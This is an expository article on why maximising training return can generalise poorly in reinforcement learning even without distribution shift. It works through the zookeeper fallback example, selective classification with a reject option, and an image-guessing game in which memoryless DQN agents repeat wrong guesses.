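# Why empirical risk minimisation can be suboptimal for generalisation in reinforcement learning, even without distribution shift

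## What empirical risk minimisation means for an agent trained on a fixed set of situations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Such agents have mastered StarCraft II, raced cars in simulators and controlled the magnetic field around the plasma in a fusion reactor (Biedenkapp, 2026, *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*). An agent usually trains in a limited number of situations and then has to cope with others. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that making the agent as good as possible in the training situations, though a natural plan, can fail even when those situations are a fair sample. The agent can behave optimally in every training situation and still do worse in new ones than it could have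 done with the same training data.

### The supervised version

The plan comes from supervised learning, where a program sees examples, each an input x paired with the right answer y, and has to predict y for new inputs. The inputs might be photographs and the answers "dog" or "cat". A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, in the simplest case with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What matters is the true error of a predictor f, its expected loss over the distribution D that produces the examples:

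$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows D. Anybody can compute the average loss over the n examples in hand:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of picking the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give the simplest case in lecture notes for a course at Georgia Tech, where the rule is used to choose from a finite list of classifiers by computing the average loss of each.

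The law of large numbers is the reason to expect ERM to work. For any predictor fixed in advance, the average loss on the sample approaches the true error as n grows. But ERM chooses its predictor after seeing the sample. The chosen predictor fits that sample partly by luck, so its average loss there tends to underestimate its true error. If the set of candidates is rich enough, it will include some that have memorised the examples. Supervised learning still works fairly well in practice. Ghosh and colleagues accept that ERM generalises there, provided that the data distribution does not change and the learning method has suitable inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others.

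### States, actions and levels

A maze game can illustrate the definitions for an agent. A computer generates the levels, each with its own walls and exit, and the screen shows the whole maze.

Consider a single level. The *state* is everything that bears on what can happen next: the walls, the exit and the agent's position. The *actions* are the moves. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 on reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. A Markov decision process (MDP) puts these together with a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and with a distribution over starting states. The *return* of an episode is its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1:

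$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, so the best behaviour in the maze is to take the shortest path.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent one may also use what happened earlier in the episode. Either kind can be deterministic or involve chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves the classical result that every such discounted MDP with finitely many actions has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state.

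The proof relies on the Markov property, under which the probabilities of what follows depend only on the current state and the agent's later actions, not on how the agent reached that state. The highest return still achievable is therefore a function of the state alone, V\*(s). An agent can achieve it by always taking an action that maximises the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state. Remembering the past would not improve on this, and neither would randomising, since an average over several actions never exceeds the best of them.

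The result depends on the agent seeing the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only an observation. If the screen showed just the squares next to the agent, two corridors could look identical but require opposite moves, and remembering the route would help the agent choose.

The whole game, with all its levels, is a *contextual* MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the term for problems whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden, unchanging parameter, the context. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. Ghosh and colleagues write each state as a pair (c, s′), where the context c stays the same for a whole episode and s′ changes from step to step. In the maze game, c is the level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*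 (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same scheme to Procgen, a widely used suite of games with computer-generated levels. Each Procgen game is one contextual MDP, and the context is the random seed that determines the level.

Hallak's contexts are hidden, but in other problems the agent can observe them. Biedenkapp gives a toy example with two contexts and two actions, in which the reward is 1 if the action and the context differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees the context can earn 1 every time. If both contexts are equally likely, an agent that does not see the context earns ½ on average on its first move, whatever it does. Kirk and colleagues point out that a contextual MDP is an ordinary MDP only if the agent observes the context; otherwise it is a POMDP. In the maze game, the agent observes the context because the whole layout is on the screen. The context is also observed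 in the cases that make the claim of Ghosh and colleagues surprising, because missing information cannot explain a failure there.

### Averaging over levels

Suppose now that the developer has n training levels, with contexts c₁ to cₙ, and write R_c(π) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, carry the supervised definitions over directly. The quantity the developer can measure is the average return over the sample, and the quantity the developer cares about is the expected return over the whole distribution p of contexts:

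$$\hat J_n(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{c_i}(\pi) \qquad\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\,R_c(\pi)$$

For an agent, ERM means choosing a policy with the highest Ĵₙ, called a *training-optimal* policy. Standard training algorithms are designed to find such a policy but only approximate it.

When empirical risk minimisation is applied to reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a labelled photograph in supervised learning is a whole level rather than a single step of play. In the standard Procgen protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, or about 125,000 steps per level. That is plenty of experience for mastering those levels, but it is still a sample of only 200 levels from the game, and further practice on them does not make the sample larger.

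The boundary between contexts is partly a matter of convention. Irpan and Song note that a researcher can fix the random seed of a stochastic MDP and treat each seed as a separate deterministic environment. An agent may then "memorise" a few seeds of one environment, or master one environment and fail in similar ones, and both are failures to generalise. Kirk and colleagues prefer to leave ordinary randomness inside the MDP because nobody can choose the seed in the real world.

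*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same pair of objectives for simulated robots under changing physics. The paper notes that the training average is a sampling estimate of the true objective if the training contexts come from the test distribution. With few contexts, the estimate can be far off, and maximising it typically produces an overfitted policy.

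### Training return, test return and the best return the data allow

Discussions of overfitting in reinforcement learning often run together three quantities. Write π̂ for the ERM policy and 𝒟 for the training data.

| Quantity | Formula | In the maze game |
|---|---|---|
| Training return of the ERM policy | Ĵₙ(π̂) | How well it does on the training levels |
| Test return of the ERM policy | J(π̂) | How well the same policy does on new levels |
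| Best expected test return from the same data | max over π of E[J(π) given 𝒟] | How well the best choice of policy would be expected to do on new levels |

The expectation in the last row averages over the environments that are still possible given the training data, weighted by their probability. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy with the highest expected return is an optimal solution to a problem they call the epistemic POMDP. This return is generally lower than max J(π), the return of a player who already knows how every level works, because no method can learn this from a limited sample.

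The *generalisation gap* is a policy's training return minus its test return. Ghosh and colleagues instead compare the ERM policy's test return with the best expected test return. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ERM policy solves 99% of the training mazes and 70% of new ones, a gap of 29 points. If no method could be expected to solve more than 70% of new mazes after training on this many levels, ERM is not suboptimal. If another policy solves only 85% of the training mazes but could be expected to solve 80% of new ones, ERM falls ten points short. The gap for the ERM policy is 29 points in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether ERM is suboptimal.

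The generalisation gap is misleading in other ways too. A random policy has no gap, as Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) note in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A method can also shrink the gap by making the agent perform worse in training without improving its test performance. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods primarily by test performance and using the gap as a supplementary measure.

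For a policy that really is training-optimal, though, the gap does set a limit. Let π\* be the policy that is best on the whole distribution. By definition π̂ scores at least as well as π\* on the training sample. Since π\* does not depend on which levels the sample happens to contain, its average training return equals its test return, and no policy learned from limited data can beat that test return. On average over possible samples and environments, then:

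training return of π̂ ≥ test return of π\* ≥ best expected test return ≥ test return of π̂

The average loss from using ERM is therefore at most the average generalisation gap of the ERM policy. When the gap is large, the loss may be large too, but it need not be.

### What "no distribution shift" promises

Without distribution shift, the training and test contexts are drawn independently from the same distribution. Irpan and Song call the error in this case *out-of-sample* and use *out-of-distribution* for error on a different distribution. Procgen fits the definition because its 200 training seeds are a uniform random sample of all seeds and the test covers the full range. Some work, such as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also requires that no training context appear in the test set. This prevents memorised levels from raising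 the test score and does not by itself introduce a shift.

The condition of no distribution shift applies only to contexts, not to the states an agent reaches within them. A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but an agent that takes a wrong turn in a new maze changes which states it sees next, and may reach the kind of dead end that a training-optimal policy never enters. Training may not have prepared it for such states because, as *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains, a policy can get the highest possible training return by acting correctly only in the states that optimal play passes through. What the policy would do in other states doesn't affect that return, so ERM doesn't constrain it.

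Jiang and colleagues tested two learners on a five-by-five grid. In training the agent always started in one corner, and at test it started in another, with the same goal. One learner explored by making occasional random moves, the other by favouring actions it had tried less often. Both soon found the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the second learner reliably took the best route, while the first did much worse and its results varied widely from run to run. Strictly speaking, this experiment does contain a distribution shift, since the training start never varies. It is evidence that an agent can behave optimally in training and still leave parts of the environment unlearned, but not that ERM fails on a fair sample. Jiang and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in Procgen when an agent mistakenly enters states that it rarely visited in training. They compare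 this to a known problem in imitation learning, where a learner's small errors take it away from the situations its teacher demonstrated and then compound.

An agent can't reach some test states however much it explores during training. If a new level has a background colour that no training level had, no sequence of moves in the training levels leads to its states. Weltevrede and colleagues still count such a level as in-distribution if its starting state comes from the same distribution as the training levels' starting states.

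### One policy for every level

An agent can also do badly on new levels for a more mundane reason, which is that different levels require incompatible behaviour. To exclude this, Irpan and Song proposed the *principle of unchanged optimality*, under which a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in all its training, validation and test tasks. They argue that supervised learning meets this condition automatically, because a picture cannot have both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label, so some function always gives the best answer on every input.

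The rule can easily fail in reinforcement learning. Irpan and Song's example is a simulated robot whose gravity changes from task to task while its observations contain only the positions and velocities of its joints. Low and high gravity require different actions for the same observation, so no memoryless policy is optimal for both, including the one with the highest average return. The problem can be fixed by adding the gravity setting to the observation or by letting the policy use its history, from which it can infer the setting.

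A fully observed contextual MDP always satisfies the principle. Its state includes the context, and the classical theorem guarantees a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, and therefore in every level. But Irpan and Song note that even then "not all maximizers" of the average training return maximise the return over the full distribution, so maximising training return may not find the optimal policy.

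Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. The four training tasks differ in starting position and background colour. A policy that uses only the agent's position to move towards the centre is optimal for any colour. But along the optimal training paths, each colour always goes with the same move, so a policy that depends only on colour also earns a perfect training score. Ordinary training produced an agent that failed on new colours. The agent handled new colours when each training episode began with pure exploration, which made it learn from many more positions in each colour.

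In the cross-shaped grid, the policy that generalises is itself training-optimal, so a better way of choosing among the training-optimal policies would be enough to find it. Ghosh and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with limited data, the best policy to deploy may be suboptimal in every training context, so ERM rules it out. For example, a robotic zookeeper in an unfamiliar zoo finds the otters more reliably by looking through windows than by relying on its own reading of the map.

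## The zookeeper example worked through with numbers

Ghosh and colleagues introduce their argument with a robotic zookeeper that trains in a limited number of zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. The robot can peek through the habitat windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. It can also follow the zoo's hand-drawn map. Once it has learned the maps of its training zoos, it follows them without a mistake, but it may misread a new one. Its success rate with new maps is q.

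The map contains all the information needed to find the otters, so a robot that could read any map would find them every time and have no reason to look through a window. Peeking is a *fallback action*, one that does tolerably well in every situation but is never best for an agent that fully understands its situation.

Counting each success as a return of 1, the training and test returns are:

$$\hat J_n(\text{map})=1,\quad \hat J_n(\text{peek})=0.95 \qquad\qquad J(\text{map})=q,\quad J(\text{peek})=0.95$$

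ERM picks the map whatever q is, because it compares only the two training figures. As Ghosh and colleagues note, this is the wrong choice if the map leads the robot to the otters in fewer than 95% of new zoos. Relying on the map lowers the robot's success rate by one percentage point if it succeeds with 94% of new maps, and by 35 points if it succeeds with 60%. More training zoos would normally raise q, and with enough of them the map would be the better choice.

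### Clear maps and scrawled maps

A single success rate can hide differences between maps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of maps are clear and 30% are scrawled, and that the robot can tell which is which. In new zoos it succeeds with 99% of the clear maps and 60% of the scrawled ones. Its overall success in new zoos then depends on its strategy:

- always using the map: 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 87.3%
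- always peeking: 95%
- peeking only when the map is scrawled: 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 97.8%

The training zoos contain the same mixture, but there the robot has learned every map, including the scrawled ones.

| Strategy | Success in training zoos | Success in new zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the map | 100% | 87.3% |
| Peek only when the map is scrawled | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Always peek | 95% | 95% |

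The strategy with the best training score does worst in new zoos. ERM chooses this strategy, which scores 10.5 points lower there than peeking only at scrawled maps.

For any particular map, the robot should peek if its chance of success with that map is below 95%. This matters even when always using the map is better than always peeking. For example, if the robot succeeded with 99% of the easier nine tenths of new maps and 69% of the rest, q would be 96%, but peeking in the hard tenth of zoos would raise its success rate to 98.6%.

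Peeking whenever the map is scrawled lowers the training score by 1.5 points only because the robot also peeks in zoos whose scrawled maps it has already learned. Another robot might use the map in every zoo it recognised and peek only when a scrawled map was new. It would score 100% in training and, if no zoo came up twice, 97.8% in new zoos. This policy ties in training with always using the map, so ERM does not favour either one, as with the training-optimal policies in the cross-shaped grid. The claim that ERM leads to always using the map therefore assumes that the robot treats old and new zoos alike. If a learner can treat them differently, the result depends on its inductive biases. Since training has rewarded the robot for following every map, it would naturally generalise by following new maps too.

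### Why the map's training score is too high

Training fits the robot's map reading to the particular maps it trains on, so the map strategy has a generalisation gap of 1 − q, which is 12.7 points in the example with scrawled maps. The robot can't fit peeking to a particular zoo, so the measured 95% for peeking is accurate. ERM therefore compares an inflated score for the map strategy with an accurate score for peeking.

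A robot with a ready-made map reader that cannot adapt to the training zoos would misread training maps about as often as new ones, so its errors would show up in the training score. ERM would then choose peeking over the map, because the strategies differ by 7.7 points, while the standard error of the map's score over 200 training zoos would be √(0.873 × 0.127 / 200), or about 2.4 points. The failure therefore requires both a fallback action and a reader flexible enough to fit the training maps.

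### Setting some zoos aside

A careful developer would not trust the training score, and could train the robot in some zoos and test it in others. With 200 held-out zoos, the map's success rate would come out near 87.3%, clearly below 95%, so the developer would have the robot peek. This standard precaution is enough to choose correctly between always using the map and always peeking.

The held-out success rate alone is not enough to gain the remaining 2.8 points, because different situations can produce the same rate. If the robot had an 87.3% chance of success with every new map, it could do no better than peek every time. If some maps are clear and others scrawled, it can reach 97.8%, but only if it has some sign of how likely it is to misread each map.

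Researchers on *selective classification*, in which a classifier may decline to answer, combine such a sign with held-out data. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured a trained image classifier's confidence by the highest probability it gave to any label. The classifier answers only if this confidence reaches a threshold, which they chose using about 5,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 93.5% of the time when it had to answer every time. With a threshold chosen to keep errors below 1%, it answered 78.6% of a separate set of test images and got 0.9% of those answers wrong. The classifier's own probabilities ranked the images by confidence, so the held-out images were used only to choose the threshold.

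That ranking may be poor, and held-out data often do little to improve it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examined the common practice of rescaling confidence scores so that, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. If rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, a classifier that answers a fixed share of cases will answer the same ones as before. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a popular method that barely changes the order made the probabilities more accurate but left the shortfall from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most. For the zookeeper, rescaling could help decide how low a score should make the robot peek, but it couldn't separate scrawled maps from clear ones if both received the same scores.

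A developer could also train a second model on the held-out zoos to predict which maps the robot will misread. Rabanser and Papernot include such models among the methods that can improve the ranking. But the held-out zoos then become training data, so if the second model is flexible enough to memorise them, the developer needs fresh zoos to test it.

Validation is even harder when the fallback is absent from training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies agents that must decide when to hand control to an expert they never met in training, in environments that also differ from the training ones. It proposes a new validation method for this case.

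### The same failure with a single decision

Another objection is that the zookeeper example doesn't depend on the sequential structure of reinforcement learning, which Ghosh and colleagues argue calls for new approaches to generalisation. The zookeeper makes only one decision that matters, whether to trust the map, and a one-shot classifier faces the same decision if it can decline to answer and take a small penalty.

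Such classifiers have a long history. According to Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Chow was already studying them in 1970. In the usual set-up a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and declining costs some amount c in between. Answering with the most probable label has an expected cost of one minus that label's probability. The best policy, known as Chow's rule and set out in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), is therefore to decline whenever

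$$\max_y P(y\mid x)\le 1-c$$

and otherwise to give the most probable label. With c = 0.05 the threshold is 95%, as in the zoo. Answering corresponds to following the map, and declining to peeking, which fails 5% of the time.

Suppose the classifier is right on 99% of the easier 70% of new photographs and on 60% of the rest. Its average loss is 0.127 if it always answers, 0.05 if it always declines, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022 if it declines only on the hard ones. Subtracting these losses from 1 gives the zookeeper's 87.3%, 95% and 97.8%. But a classifier that has memorised the labels of its training photographs has a loss of 0 on each one it answers and 0.05 on each one it declines, so ERM never favours declining.

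In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) found that a network can learn to decline in this way and then largely stop. They gave the network an extra output for abstaining and penalised it for using it. They also smudged 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels, so that the sensible response to a smudge was to abstain. With a fixed penalty, the network learned to do this at first, but as training went on it began to memorise the random labels. Its abstention rate fell steeply, and its performance on validation images suffered.

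According to a lemma in the same paper, with a fixed penalty the abstention rate eventually goes to 0 or 1. If the penalty is very small, the network abstains on everything and stops learning. Otherwise, training keeps raising the probability of the recorded label until abstaining no longer reduces the loss. The researchers recommend using a validation set to find the point at which the abstention rate is right. As in the zoo example, fitting the training examples removes the incentive to use the fallback. The parallel is imperfect, since a better reader could make out a scrawled map, whereas nobody can predict a random label.

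The loss function in Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, creates a similar pressure. Their network divides a stake between the m possible labels and a reserve, and its score for an image with correct label y is

$$\log(o\,b_y+b_0)$$

Here b_y is the share bet on the correct label, b₀ is the reserve, and the payoff o lies between 1 and m. A large reserve signals that the network should abstain, and the method uses a validation set to choose the threshold for abstaining. Once the network has memorised an image's label, however, it scores best by betting everything on that label, because o is greater than 1.

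ERM can handle an option to decline if the learner is limited in what it can fit. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes earlier work that learned a predictor together with a rule for declining. The guarantees in that work depend on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. If the models fit random labels poorly, the training loss stays close to the true loss, as it did for the ready-made map reader.

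A learner can also avoid relying on a single model that fits the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a classifier that answers only when all candidate rules consistent with its training data agree. As *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts, they showed in 2010 that with noise-free labels and finitely many candidate rules, such a classifier can learn perfectly, and the share of cases it answers approaches 1 as the data grow.

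The zookeeper's problem differs from plain 0–1 classification because it has a fallback action, not because it involves a sequence of decisions. If a classifier has to answer, its best response to any photograph is the most probable label, whether that label has a probability of 99% or 40%, so overconfidence does no harm as long as the classifier ranks that label first. With a fallback, the size of the probability matters too. The robot should follow a map it has a 99% chance of reading correctly and peek if the chance is 60%. It doesn't need the exact probability because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. But when a learner has fitted all its training examples, they all appear to lie on the side where it is safe to follow the map.

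Making decisions in sequence still matters, because it gives an agent more fallbacks. Ghosh and colleagues note that an agent can steer towards states it is confident about. It can also gather information and change its behaviour within an episode, as in a game of repeated guesses. A classifier can decline to answer only if somebody adds that option, whereas a task with many steps often already has a slower or safer route. So the conditions for the failure are probably more common in reinforcement learning.

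### Training agents to use a fallback

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tried to produce agents that find the fallback for themselves. In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which amounts to asking for help, always gives 0.25. The agent isn't told that this action is special. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing, for which no digit was correct. An agent that relied on a single network's reward predictions chose the eleventh action less than 2% of the time.

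Their alternative is to train many networks to predict the rewards, each with a different starting point and order of examples. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of the paper, explained that this helps because the eleventh action's reward never varies, so all the networks learn to predict the same constant for it, even for strange images. Their predictions for the other actions diverge on images unlike those in training. The algorithm repeatedly samples N of the networks and improves the policy's reward under the k networks that predict the least reward for it. In the most cautious version, with k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help with 29% of the clothing images when it learned one policy for all of them, and with 89% when the algorithm computed a policy for each image separately.

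The agent needs enough data to learn that its fallback is safe. With noise added to the rewards and only 1% of the digits used for training, making the algorithm more pessimistic did not make the agent more cautious. In a driving task without a designated safe action, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but on the road itself afterwards. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

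These results involve distribution shift, because the agents were trained on digits and tested on clothing. On new digits from the usual test set, all the agents were right at least 96.9% of the time and asked for help in less than 2% of cases, so caution could improve little. The cautious agent's criterion also differs from the zookeeper's. An agent maximising expected reward should ask for help only when no digit has more than a 25% chance of being correct, whereas the cautious agent guards against the worst predictions in its sample and may ask more often.

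A more direct approach is to reward good use of the fallback during training. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained AI agents that could ask a human for missing information, and rewarded them for well-judged questions. Training on database tasks alone also improved the agents' requests for help on software engineering tasks, and vice versa.

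## The image-guessing game, solved on paper and run as an experiment

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an image-guessing game. Unlike the zookeeper, the agent in this game finds out after each guess whether it was right and can try again. An agent that ignores this feedback can still get a perfect score in training, but on new images it does much worse than an agent that uses the feedback.

Each episode uses a single picture throughout. At every step the agent names a label, such as "coat". A wrong label gives a reward of −1 and the agent has to guess again, while the right one gives 0 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of wrong guesses. The picture is the context, and the agent sees all of it. Since the picture determines the label, the best possible policy is deterministic and memoryless, and names the right label at once.

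An agent with limited training data cannot always do this. Many ways of labelling pictures fit the training data 𝒟 perfectly but disagree about a new picture x. Averaging their predictions, weighted by how probable each way of labelling is, gives a probability p(y|x,𝒟) for each label y. For a training picture, the recorded label has probability 1. Suppose that for some new picture the probabilities are 0.6 for "coat", 0.3 for "pullover" and 0.1 for "dress". These probabilities describe what this agent can work out from its own data. The picture itself isn't ambiguous, and an agent with more training data might recognise it as a pullover.

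### One guess or many

Consider first a game that ends after a single guess. If π(y) is the probability that the policy names label y, its expected return is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\,\bigl(\pi(y)-1\bigr)$$

This is linear in π, so moving probability from a less likely label to a more likely one always helps. In this case, which is ordinary classification, the best policy says "coat" every time and is wrong 40% of the time. Guessing labels at random in proportion to their probabilities would be wrong 54% of the time.

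With repeated guesses, an agent that remembers what it has tried can do better than stick to its answer. Naming a label that has already failed is a certain waste, so the agent should try each label at most once, and only the order is left to decide. If the agent tries label y on guess number T(y), the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\,\bigl(T(y)-1\bigr)$$

The best order runs from the most likely label to the least likely. If the agent tries a less likely label just before a more likely one, swapping them saves a guess when the more likely label is right and adds one when the less likely label is right, so the swap helps on average. Here the best order gives an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses, whereas starting with "pullover" would give 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues call this policy process of elimination and prove that it is also best with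 discounting.

The rule is well known in information theory, where researchers study how quickly an adversary can find a secret by asking "Is it this one?". *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) states that the same guessing order is optimal and calls the resulting expected number of guesses the *guesswork*. In the example, the guesswork is 1.5, including the final, correct guess.

### Guessing without memory

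After a wrong guess, a memoryless agent sees the same thing as before, so it has to use the same probabilities π. If it is deterministic, it names the same label for the rest of the episode. With a limit of 20 steps, an agent that always says "coat" makes no wrong guesses 60% of the time and 20 wrong guesses the other 40%, which averages 8. Without a limit, the average is infinite. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) compares such a policy to looking for a cookie that may be in either of two jars and always opening the left one.

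Random guessing avoids this trap. If the right label is y, each guess succeeds with probability π(y), so the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. With no step limit, the expected number of wrong guesses is then

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

Guessing uniformly among the three labels gives 2 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to p also gives 2, because every fraction in the sum equals 1. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post that sets out the derivation for a forgetful chef searching a cookbook, describes this tie as surprising. Proportional guessing finds a coat sooner than uniform guessing, but it needs ten guesses on average to find a dress.

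The best memoryless policy lies between the two. A little extra probability on label y reduces the expected number of guesses at a rate of p(y)/π(y)². At the optimum this rate must be the same for every label, because otherwise moving some probability from one label to another would help. So π(y) must be proportional to the square root of p(y). In the example the agent says "coat" 47% of the time, "pullover" 33% and "dress" 19%. A coat is six times as likely as a dress, but the agent names it only about 2.4 times as often. The expected number of wrong guesses is

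$$\Bigl(\sum_y\sqrt{p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)}\Bigr)^2-1\approx 1.68$$

Eysenbach and Levine derived this rule before Ghosh and colleagues did, for problems such as trying treatments on a patient with an unknown illness until one works. Graduate Descent credits it to a 2008 paper by Press. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (Kumar, Sunny and colleagues, 2020) connects guessing with data compression and proves a general inequality from which the rule also follows. In that paper's terms, the logarithm of the smallest expected number of guesses is the Rényi entropy of order ½, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread.

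A mixture of the two approaches does better than any memoryless policy here. An agent could say "coat" first and, if that fails, guess uniformly among all three labels. It needs to remember only that its first guess failed. In the 40% of cases where "coat" is wrong, the agent makes that mistake and two more on average, so it averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 wrong guesses overall.

| Policy | Uses memory? | Expected wrong guesses |
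|---|---|---|
| Always name the likeliest label (20-step limit) | No | 8 |
| Guess uniformly | No | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to p | No | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to √p | No | 1.68 |
| Name the likeliest label, then guess uniformly | Yes | 1.2 |
| Process of elimination | Yes | 0.5 |

Randomness can substitute for memory, but it leads to more wrong guesses because the agent has to give less likely labels some probability from the first guess. The square-root policy's first guess is right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that starts with "coat". Even on an easy picture, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the square-root policy makes 0.42 wrong guesses on average, while an agent that uses process of elimination makes 0.03.

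The loss from sticking to one answer grows with the number of guesses the game allows. With one guess, always saying "coat" and process of elimination both average 0.4 mistakes. With two guesses they average 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, and with 20 they average 8 and 0.5.

The discount factor has a similar effect. Ghosh and colleagues give the expected return of a memoryless policy for a general γ as

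$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\,\frac{\pi(y)-1}{1-\gamma\,(1-\pi(y))}$$

At γ = 0 only the first guess counts, and the formula reduces to the one for classification. Differentiating it shows that always guessing the most likely label is the best memoryless policy only if the ratio of the second most likely label's probability to the most likely label's is at most (1 − γ)². For the coat and the pullover this ratio is ½, so some randomness helps once γ exceeds about 0.29. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, always guessing the most likely label is best only if the second most likely is at least 10,000 times less likely.

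### The experiment with clothing pictures

Ghosh and colleagues ran the game on FashionMNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures from the training set and tested it on the separate test set, so there was no distribution shift.

The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from taking each action and then behaving optimally. It chooses the action with the highest estimate. On a training picture, the correct value is 0 for the right label and −1 for every wrong label, because an agent behaving optimally would name the right label on its next guess. These values can understate the harm of a mistake on a new picture, where the agent may not know the right label and may repeat its mistake until the episode reaches the experiment's 20-step limit.

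DQN normally learns from a replay buffer, a store of its past experience. Here the researchers filled the buffer in advance with all 100,000 possible transitions, one for each of the ten guesses on each of the 10,000 training pictures. Incomplete exploration, which Jiang and colleagues blame for some failures in Procgen, therefore cannot explain the results below.

The researchers compared DQN with two other policies. One copied DQN's first guess and, if it was wrong, chose uniformly at random among all ten labels from then on. The other used process of elimination, with probabilities from a separate classifier trained on the same 10,000 pictures with the same network architecture.

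All three policies performed equally well in training, but DQN had the lowest return on the test pictures. It did as well as possible when its first guess was right, but when that guess was wrong, it repeated it at every later step.

If its first guess is wrong, DQN loses 20 points. The policy that switches to random guessing after a mistake makes about 7.8 further mistakes on average in the remaining 19 steps, for a total of 8.8. Process of elimination makes between one and nine mistakes in all, depending on how far down its list the right label is. If, as an invented example, the first guess were wrong for 10% of new pictures, the average returns would be −2 for DQN, −0.88 for random guessing after a mistake, and between −0.1 and −0.9 for process of elimination.

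The comparison with random guessing is easier to interpret. Both policies make the same first guess, so the whole difference in their test returns comes from what they do after a mistake. Process of elimination has its own classifier, and part of its advantage could come from more accurate first guesses. The researchers also wrote the elimination rule themselves, so their experiment shows that a better policy exists for the same training data but doesn't test whether an agent could learn one.

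Ghosh and colleagues designed the game to make their point, and several of its features favour the adaptive policies. The feedback is always correct, and the step limit determines how much a repeated mistake lowers the score. A mistake also has no effect except on the score, whereas a robot that drops a glass cannot try another grip. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often agents fail this way in other tasks, or how much they lose. But one clear case is enough to refute the general claim that doing as well as possible in training is sufficient when the test contexts come from the same distribution. The game is also simple enough that the cause is easy to identify, which is much harder in a video game.

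### Why adding memory is not enough

Giving the agent a memory, for example with a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, would let it use process of elimination, but maximising training return gives it no incentive to do so.

A training-optimal agent labels every training picture correctly on its first guess, so it never has to follow up a wrong guess on those pictures. After wrongly guessing "coat" on a new picture, one such agent might try its second choice, another might guess at random, and another might repeat "coat" until time runs out. All of them have a perfect training return because they differ only in situations that never arise in training. Which one the developer gets depends on the learning algorithm and its inductive biases.

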